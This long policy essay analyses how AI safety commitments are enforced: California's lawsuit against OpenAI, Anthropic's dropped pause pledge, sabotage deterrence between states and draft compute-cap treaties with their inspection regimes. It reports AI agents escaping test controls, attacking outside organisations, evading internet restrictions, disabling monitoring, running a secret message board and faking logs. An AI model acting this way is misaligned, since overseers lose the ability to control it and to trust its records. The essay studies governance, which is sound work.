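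Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Another outlet dates a subpoena to October, and both may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks and that other attorneys general were still investigating. Eight states had sued OpenAI in October, but over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users.

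California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

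The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. The state could still raise a breach of SB 53, because the unfair competition law also forbids unlawful business practices. Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. They also let the state argue about what OpenAI told the public, which is easier to judge than whether OpenAI followed an ambiguous framework.

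California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger, because courts can count each time a company made a misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

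California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This could matter more than the fines because, as with export controls, violators are easier to deter if they also lose what they gained. But it will be difficult to show how much of OpenAI's profit came from careless testing.

Only Bonta can bring a case under SB 53, but every state has a consumer-protection law. If sixteen attorneys general each had a 10% chance of suing over a violation and decided independently, the chance that at least one would sue would be about 81%. In practice, attorneys general watch one another, so the true figure could be much lower if each waits for someone else to pay for the lawsuit. Still, a company that has reached an understanding with one state cannot assume the others will accept it.

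### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not provide the safeguards in time. No outsider could enforce this. Anthropic had to decide whether the condition was met and then impose the pause or delay on itself, so it faced the commitment problem as both the enforcer of the pledge and the party that might break it.

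The promise had weakened before 2026. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2025, said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without adequate protections. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) objected that competing companies should never have the discretion to drop vital safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025.

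Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also promises to publish regular risk reports and plans for improving safety.

Anthropic's main argument was that a company that stopped alone might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping its own training would not have helped anyone. This is plausible if rivals are close behind and less careful, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and asked to be judged by it.

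Critics said that the promise had disappeared just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. The new condition is also hard to check. Outsiders can compare released models, but a lead also depends on unreleased ones, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. If three developers are roughly level and each promises to pause only when clearly ahead, none of them has to pause, even if all three would prefer a joint pause.

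One can defend the change on Schelling's terms. A narrower promise that a company will keep is worth more than a broader one that nobody expects it to keep, which may give the public false comfort. Anthropic also made the change openly and gave its reasons. SB 53 probably had little influence on the decision, since Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with that law and treats the scaling policy as voluntary.

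### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies stopped some of their work. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and improves by being rewarded for good results.

| Company's announcement | Work stopped | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
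| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had confidence in added safeguards |

OpenAI's August pause seems to have cost it little. The company began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released a new model. OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale throughout. At a yearly rate of $40 billion, two weeks of OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.5 billion, and the company presumably lost only a small fraction of that.

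Anthropic probably gave up even less by pausing. The pause affected particular tests and training environments, and the company released new models on 1 and 22 September. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so it had good reason to fix the problem whatever its policy required.

The September pause was more serious. An agent in training had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then most other work with its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Google announced its new flagship model the week the decision became public. Of either company's acts of restraint, this was the greatest sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release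 while rivals brought out theirs.

These pauses show that frontier developers can sometimes stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a company will keep a pledge. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and fifteen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing two weeks before it announced the first pause. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would also have invited lawsuits. A company in that position may pause to protect itself, even if it has made no pledge. A pledge is harder to keep when the company has caused no public harm, has a rival just behind it and finds a problem that nobody outside knows about.

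### The White House accord and outside evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the problem of one company pausing alone in an essay on 12 September. He called for industry coordination on the pace of development and for global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal penalty. Even if the government were certain to respond when a company ignored it, the company would face only some embarrassment.

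A voluntary promise can also gain legal force, because an attorney general can sue a company for deception if it tells customers that it follows the accord and it doesn't. California is making much the same argument about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. Promises specific enough to prove false therefore have some legal backing, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

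According to Reuters, OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing rogue behaviour by its models, under which it would err towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later California accused it of withholding the full list of incidents from investigators. OpenAI has disclosed some damaging findings since September, including that its agents could disable monitoring. But a company that chooses which incidents to publish can be generally open and still withhold the cases that matter most to a prosecutor.

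Evaluators inside a company could raise the detection probability p considerably, since they might see failures that never reach the public. Their value depends on what they may look at and whom they may tell. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. It also reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. METR still found the secret message board and the faked logs.

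An evaluator that needs a company's permission has to consider whether the company will invite it back. It would be more independent if it had a fixed term, could choose what to examine and could report to a regulator without the company's consent. Companies would reasonably want protection for trade secrets and details that could help hackers, but confidential reports to the regulator would mostly address that concern.

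### New York, Illinois and mandatory audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53's approach. Large developers must publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, and OpenAI would earn the larger amount in about 39 minutes at its August 2026 rate.

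The more useful difference is that New York is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. An office with its own staff can ask developers what an unclear protocol means before they release a model, while an attorney general usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. However, the companies still write the protocols, and New York's attorney general still has to bring the lawsuits.

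Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor could have raised the question about GPT-5.3-Codex before its release by asking OpenAI to show either the safeguards or the text that made them unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 does not. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress are considering a bill that would require independent security audits for the most powerful models.

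Audits mainly help detect violations. They also help with punishment if the auditor's findings are public, because an attorney general then has to explain any failure to act. An auditor that the company selects and pays has some reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing, and only a handful of organisations have the skills to do the work. Having the state assign auditors, or requiring companies to change them every few years, would reduce the incentive to be lenient but not the shortage of qualified auditors.

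Audits also need a stable standard. Ayobami proposes that regulators define common risk levels through concrete examples of what a model can do and attach a fixed action to each level. A model that reached a given level could not go on sale without specified protections, even if its developer's own framework allowed it. Regulators would have to keep revising the examples, and developers would dispute them, but a company could no longer settle the dispute by rewriting its own rule. A smaller reform would leave companies in charge of their frameworks but bind each model to the version in force when its training began. A company could still weaken its framework for later models, but it could not use the weaker version to avoid delaying the launch of a model already in training.

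## Deterrence by sabotage of rival AI projects

California can sue OpenAI, but neither American nor Chinese courts can stop the other country's AI projects. A state that fears a foreign project can negotiate, try to cut off the project's chip supply, or attack it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give one country sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. If every state expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

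By early December 2026, no government had publicly acknowledged sabotaging a rival's AI project, and governments had not agreed on what would justify doing so. The cases for and against MAIM therefore rest almost entirely on argument.

### Denial and punishment

The sabotage would start with covert acts, such as tampering with a model during training. If those failed, the attacker would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the chip supply chain, and suggests that such a standoff may arise without anyone planning it.

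*Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks and compares itself to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which described a danger without recommending nuclear war. But it also recommends that governments maintain the standoff, for example by discussing which projects they would attack and by not fortifying data centres too heavily.

MAD is deterrence by punishment, which threatens to leave an offender worse off even if its act succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. For example, arming a country that might be invaded is denial, while imposing sanctions on the invader is punishment.

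Deterrence by denial eases the commitment problem because sabotage that works prevents the loss, whereas a government that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating. A state may therefore want to carry out a threat of sabotage when the time comes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, since a saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who attacked it.

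The drawback of sabotage is that it has to come before the harm, unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack. A state must act while it is still partly guessing at its rival's progress and intentions, because if it waits for proof, the rival may already be able to defend itself.

Denial also limits what a violator can lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at the think tank RAND, pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting an AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Iklé saw the same weakness in arms control, where a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had complied. Suppose a project costs a tenth of what success would be worth. It is then worth attempting unless the chance of evading sabotage is below one in ten. If success means world dominance, the cost is a far smaller fraction of the prize, and even a slim chance justifies the attempt. Denial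 alone therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as the prize grows, though a cautious government might still refuse to spend heavily on a project it will probably lose.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a rival races anyway. Limited attacks would show the rival how seriously others take the danger, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. The rival would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These results would be useful, but they would not amount to deterrence if the rival kept racing, even more slowly and with better defences.

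### A line that can be crossed gradually

Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. His example is thousands of AIs designing their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects that this threshold comes very late, because the dangerous system may be close by the time a state crosses it. AI also takes over research gradually, so it may not be clear when a state has crossed the threshold.

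Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The problem they raise is an example of what Schelling called salami tactics. He gave the example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. Each move changes so little that a parent who allowed the previous one looks unreasonable for forbidding the next, and the child ends up swimming.

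Training compute can rise in the same way. If each training run uses 20% more than the one before, thirteen increases raise the compute per run more than tenfold. Suppose each increase harms a rival by 2 units, and responding would harm the rival by 10. No single increase justifies a response, although all thirteen together do 26 units of harm. Responding to the first would be worthwhile if it stopped the whole series, but the state doing the training can always say that this increase is the last.

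A laboratory could use similar tactics against a ban on fully autonomous research, keeping a few people to approve the machines' decisions and claiming that the research is not fully autonomous. Its rivals would then have to decide how much human approval the ban requires, and whether a dispute over that justifies an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) would be too vague, and they want governments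 to clarify their limits through regular talks.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. A blackout is sudden and its victims know at once that they have been harmed, whereas automation in a foreign laboratory can be gradual, and rivals would not immediately know that it had harmed them. The grid may also have survived because no capable state had a strong reason to attack it. An ambiguous line can deter a cautious opponent from going near it, but it also gives a reluctant enforcer an excuse to decide that nobody has crossed it.

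MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in large data centres. A rival can observe either more easily than it can judge a research programme. But this line would also cover much harmless and valuable AI, so other countries would have more reason to resist it.

### Seeing the crossing in time

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not how capable its models are. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states watching chips and buildings may miss progress from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Intelligence agencies could also raise false alarms, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national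 cloud service and Washington mistook this for an attempt to build superintelligence.

Even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are such bids, and analysts flag 80% of these but also 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 real bids and 95 ordinary projects, so a flagged project would have only about a 30% chance of being a real bid.

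*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat only works if the state can detect violations, which it cannot do without the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack anyone who refuses inspection, but the invasion of Iraq shows that this can go badly wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage can fill the gap, because security at most AI companies is poor and intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology. They add that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, fears that it could take days or weeks. If so, they say, inspections could support a line drawn earlier.

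Spying would probably reveal more than satellites do, but stolen documents cannot show how capable a rival's next model will be if its developers don't know themselves. MIRI notes that companies struggle to predict this, and that a model can improve considerably after its initial training. Spying also creates new suspicions because, as Arnold points out, an agent who copies a model's design to assess the danger has also stolen what his own country needs to catch up.

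### Stopping a project or delaying it

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can usually restore an earlier copy if someone corrupts the model. Destroying the hardware is harder to undo, but a cyberattack may not reach much of it. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. A company that noticed such an attack on its chips could switch off the power before the damage spread.

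Missile strikes would do more damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Powerful states could also block the supply of replacement chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a determined government could rebuild, spread its training over several sites, or fortify them. These measures take time and money, so at present a serious physical attack would probably cause a long delay.

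Such an attack is also the most likely to start a war. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), fear that better security will make covert sabotage and cyberattacks less and less effective. MAIM would then depend on threats to fire missiles, and they consider that dangerously unstable.

The value of a delay depends on how close the competitors are. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If Chinese sabotage had set American developers back by eight months, China would have been two months ahead, and the United States would have had the same reason to attack Chinese projects. MIRI's essay describes strategy exercises in which something like this happened. The players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI programmes, which slowed both programmes but never halted development. A few role-playing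 games are weak evidence, but no real case is publicly known.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that sabotage would delay dangerous projects for some years while governments built a system of inspections. That plan requires the two governments to negotiate while they are attacking each other, or at least preparing to.

### Whether a state would risk war

The threat of retaliation may deter attacks on data centres. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear policy review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An attacker would also have to justify itself to the world, because governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

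Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change once governments understand the stakes. They consider a bid for total dominance an act of war, and sabotaging it a form of self-defence. They argue that no government would accept a rival's promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war to falling hopelessly behind.

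The earlier doubts about evidence and effectiveness affect this decision too. Let x be the chance that a suspicious project is a real bid for dominance, and k the chance that sabotage would stop it. Let D be the harm of being dominated and W the harm of war. Leaving aside other costs, sabotage is worthwhile on average only if the risk of war it creates is below

x × k × D / W.

The table assumes that war would be ten times as bad as being dominated.

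| Chance that the bid is real (x) | Chance that sabotage stops it (k) | Highest risk of war worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.3% |

A state with mediocre intelligence about a rival's AI project and unreliable means of sabotage would have to be almost sure that its attack would not start a war. It could still credibly threaten a covert cyberattack, but hardly a missile strike on a nuclear power.

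Leaders who thought domination was as bad as war would accept ten times the risk in every row. Much of the disagreement is about how bad domination would be compared with war, which fits Press's finding that governments judge threats by power and interests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear weapons. If he is right, a country that fell behind could still defend itself and would have much less reason to attack.

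### Threats that leave something to chance

A state may be able to use the risk of war to pressure a rival even if it would never choose to start one. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He imagined two mountaineers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but either can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and someone might slip. The other may give way to end the danger.

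A cyberattack on a data centre could bring two governments closer to war without either choosing it. The victim might retaliate too strongly, or mistake the attack for the opening of a war. If each attack carried a 1% risk of war, ten attacks would together carry a risk of almost 10%. Either government could stop the risk from growing by backing down, so the advantage goes to the side that will tolerate more danger, as in a game of chicken. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks chicken describes the present AI race better than the more stable deterrence of the Cold War does.

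The threat of sabotage deters only if the other side notices the danger, and covert sabotage may hide it. A company whose chips fail may blame the manufacturer. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, which is plausible as long as the victim knows it was sabotage. But they also want early attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and a victim that cannot identify the attacker will not know whose line it crossed or what would satisfy them. An attack that is easy to attribute sends a clearer warning, but it also gives the victim a target for retaliation.

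The attacker also needs to know roughly how much risk it is creating. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Both sides might also overrate their chances, since AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles. An attacker that meant to run a 1% risk could be running a much larger one. Arnold describes how fear might increase the risk further, because if each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

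### Reducing the reason to attack

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that a country ahead in AI try to make preventive war less likely by convincing its rivals that it would not use its lead to dominate them. Even partial reassurance could help, because a somewhat less frightened rival may decide that preventive war is not worth it. But a state planning to dominate the others would make the same promises, so restraint is convincing only if such a state would have to give up more than a peaceful one.

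Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks, whoever develops advanced AI first and however fast it arrives.

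These measures reduce D, the harm a state expects if its rival succeeds, or x, the chance that the rival is seeking dominance. Either change makes war less likely, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less credible, because a state that feels safer has less reason to carry it out. That is worthwhile if the main danger is war between states. But the measures do little to prevent a careless developer from losing control of its own superintelligence, which would threaten every country, however resilient its armed forces.

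*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which both sides keep racing even though they know the race could destroy them, because only the winner gains much. In its model, verifying research slows the race during development but causes instability near the end, when one side could break out and win. Sharing enough of the winner's gains with the loser removes the suicide region. Threatening sabotage does not give the loser a share, though it might help get the two sides to negotiate.

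### What an ignored crossing would teach

Neither the United States nor China has acted as if an open bid for AI dominance would bring an attack. An American executive order of November 2025 compared the urgency of its AI-for-science programme to that of the Manhattan Project (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". China did not publicly threaten to sabotage American projects in response. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

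This silence is weak evidence of how China would respond to a real recursion. Trump was talking about national leadership in AI, which is very different from machines designing their successors without human help, and China had not declared a red line. In the earlier example, excusing one clear violation cut the expected chance of punishment from 55% to 28%. If observers think it 80% likely that a state did not consider an act a violation, the same calculation lowers their estimate only to about 50%.

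Repeated silence could still do harm by making each new level of automation seem normal. A government that said nothing when machines did half of a rival's AI research would find it awkward to threaten war when the share reached 60%. An agreed line would make silence more informative, and more damaging to the state that stayed silent. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further by authorising airstrikes as a last resort.

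Covert sabotage makes it harder for other countries to tell whether a rule has been enforced. If China secretly damaged an American training run and both governments kept quiet, the American developers might become more cautious, but every other country would believe that China had not responded. China could correct that impression by admitting the attack, but Washington would then face public pressure to retaliate.

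## Proposed treaties to cap training compute

Several groups have proposed treaties to cap the compute used to train AI models, but none is in force. Unlike covert sabotage, such a treaty would put the limits, inspections and possible responses in writing.

MIRI's technical governance team published one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI believes the measures would work if governments adopted them now, but acknowledges that governments do not yet want to. Unlike the AI Act or SB 53, the draft agreement allows responses up to military force.

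### What the draft would forbid

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so another run of that size would be illegal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the limit allows. Many of these had been released for anyone to download, so governments could not withdraw them. The draft instead sets a lower limit on further training of existing models.

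| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve in writing |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

MIRI chose low compute thresholds because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

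Outsiders cannot easily see how much compute a training run uses, so the draft also regulates the chips. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and register their locations, chip types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. Countries would then update their registers every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and two weeks' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not falsely report chips as broken and use them elsewhere. Companies could still own their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

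Inspectors at declared facilities would check that operators were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The 16-chip limit keeps small owners from reaching 10^24 FLOP in any useful time. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed, or five years at a more realistic 40%. The limit is less effective against further training of existing models. The same 16 chips, which nobody would have to declare, could exceed 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or six months at 40%.

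Under the draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser would therefore not have to prove intent, which rivals would find hardest to prove under MAIM. This follows Schelling's advice to tie threats to acts that everyone can see. But a university that overshoots the limit by 5% would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The draft allows only necessary and proportionate responses, so much depends on the judgement of whoever responds.

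### Who decides that a violation occurred

Any party could question another's conduct. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the accuser could ask the coalition's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

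MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft instead requires every council member to agree. The first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves the decision to a majority of a fifteen-member council.

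| | Condition for an inspection | Can the suspected state block it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No three-quarters vote against it | No |
| Draft on the book's website | Majority of 15 council members | No |
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | Consensus of the council | Yes, if it is a member |

In both AI drafts the inspected country must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another way to stall.

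The majority rule is formally stronger, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries vote inspectors into its secret facilities. The November draft therefore relies on surveillance instead. It lets the two countries each verify compliance independently, gives both all the data the coalition collects, and forbids parties to interfere with each other's satellites. That may be enough for declared sites, where both countries have accepted inspectors in advance. If American intelligence suspected a hidden site in China, though, the United States could not send inspectors without China's consent.

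The veto also applies to findings that a party has broken the agreement. The council could demand more monitoring, make a country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force, but only by consensus. The article on the council does not exclude an accused member from the decision.

The draft gets around this by letting each party act alone. A state with credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules may take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. It would normally first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. In an emergency it could skip the early steps. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would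 make it stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government.

Letting a single state act prevents deadlock in the council but leaves the commitment problem largely in place, because that state still has to decide to act and bear the consequences. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but the target is the least likely to keep that promise, since it has already broken the agreement. The promise could matter more to the target's allies, who would have a legal reason to stay out. The council would review each action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that it had abused the power.

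The draft handles small violations badly. If China filed its register three weeks late, the council could not penalise China without its consent, and the United States could respond only with a complaint, sanctions or something worse. Schelling's remedy was a small penalty for each small offence. For example, inspectors already at declared facilities could keep 1% of a country's chips switched off for each week of delay, unless the council agreed unanimously to waive the penalty. A single veto would then keep the penalty in place, as it did under snapback.

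### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the verification of a compute cap into three tasks: watching chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop, because smaller hidden sites look more like ordinary buildings. By contrast, inspectors can cut the power to a declared facility as a last resort, and new chips come from very few manufacturers.

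Cooling equipment is the main sign that could reveal an AI computing site. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. With 1,000 H100s, the operator can use chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units.

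In the analysis behind the 10 MW limit, a data-centre classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The next table shows what an observer might notice at each site and how quickly the site could break a limit if its chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

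| H100s at the site | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

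A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore exceed MIRI's limit in a month. A site with 10,000 H100s could do so in less than the five days allowed for answering an accusation. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which would be very hard to reach in secret. A higher cap is much easier to enforce, but it allows more dangerous models. Enforcing MIRI's low cap depends mainly on knowing where the chips are.

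Outsiders know where only some frontier AI chips are. Epoch AI identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million. It looked only for large, publicly visible sites, so governments with search powers would find many more. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, so investigators would know whom to ask for their locations. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

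A government could also disguise a site, for instance by putting it inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so MIRI suggests sending inspectors to aluminium smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Random challenge inspections cannot make up for this, so inspectors would need a tip to find a hidden data centre. The draft allows 20 inspections a year in each country. In the earlier inspection game, deterring a violation at a site took a 10% chance of inspection, so 20 inspections could deter violations at 200 suspect sites. The world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, and inspectors looking for a hidden one would have to consider other buildings as well.

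To encourage tips, the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancels contracts that would silence them. Whistleblowing is more likely to expose large sites. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a site with 100 employees has a 63% chance of exposure that year, and a site with ten has less than a 10% chance.

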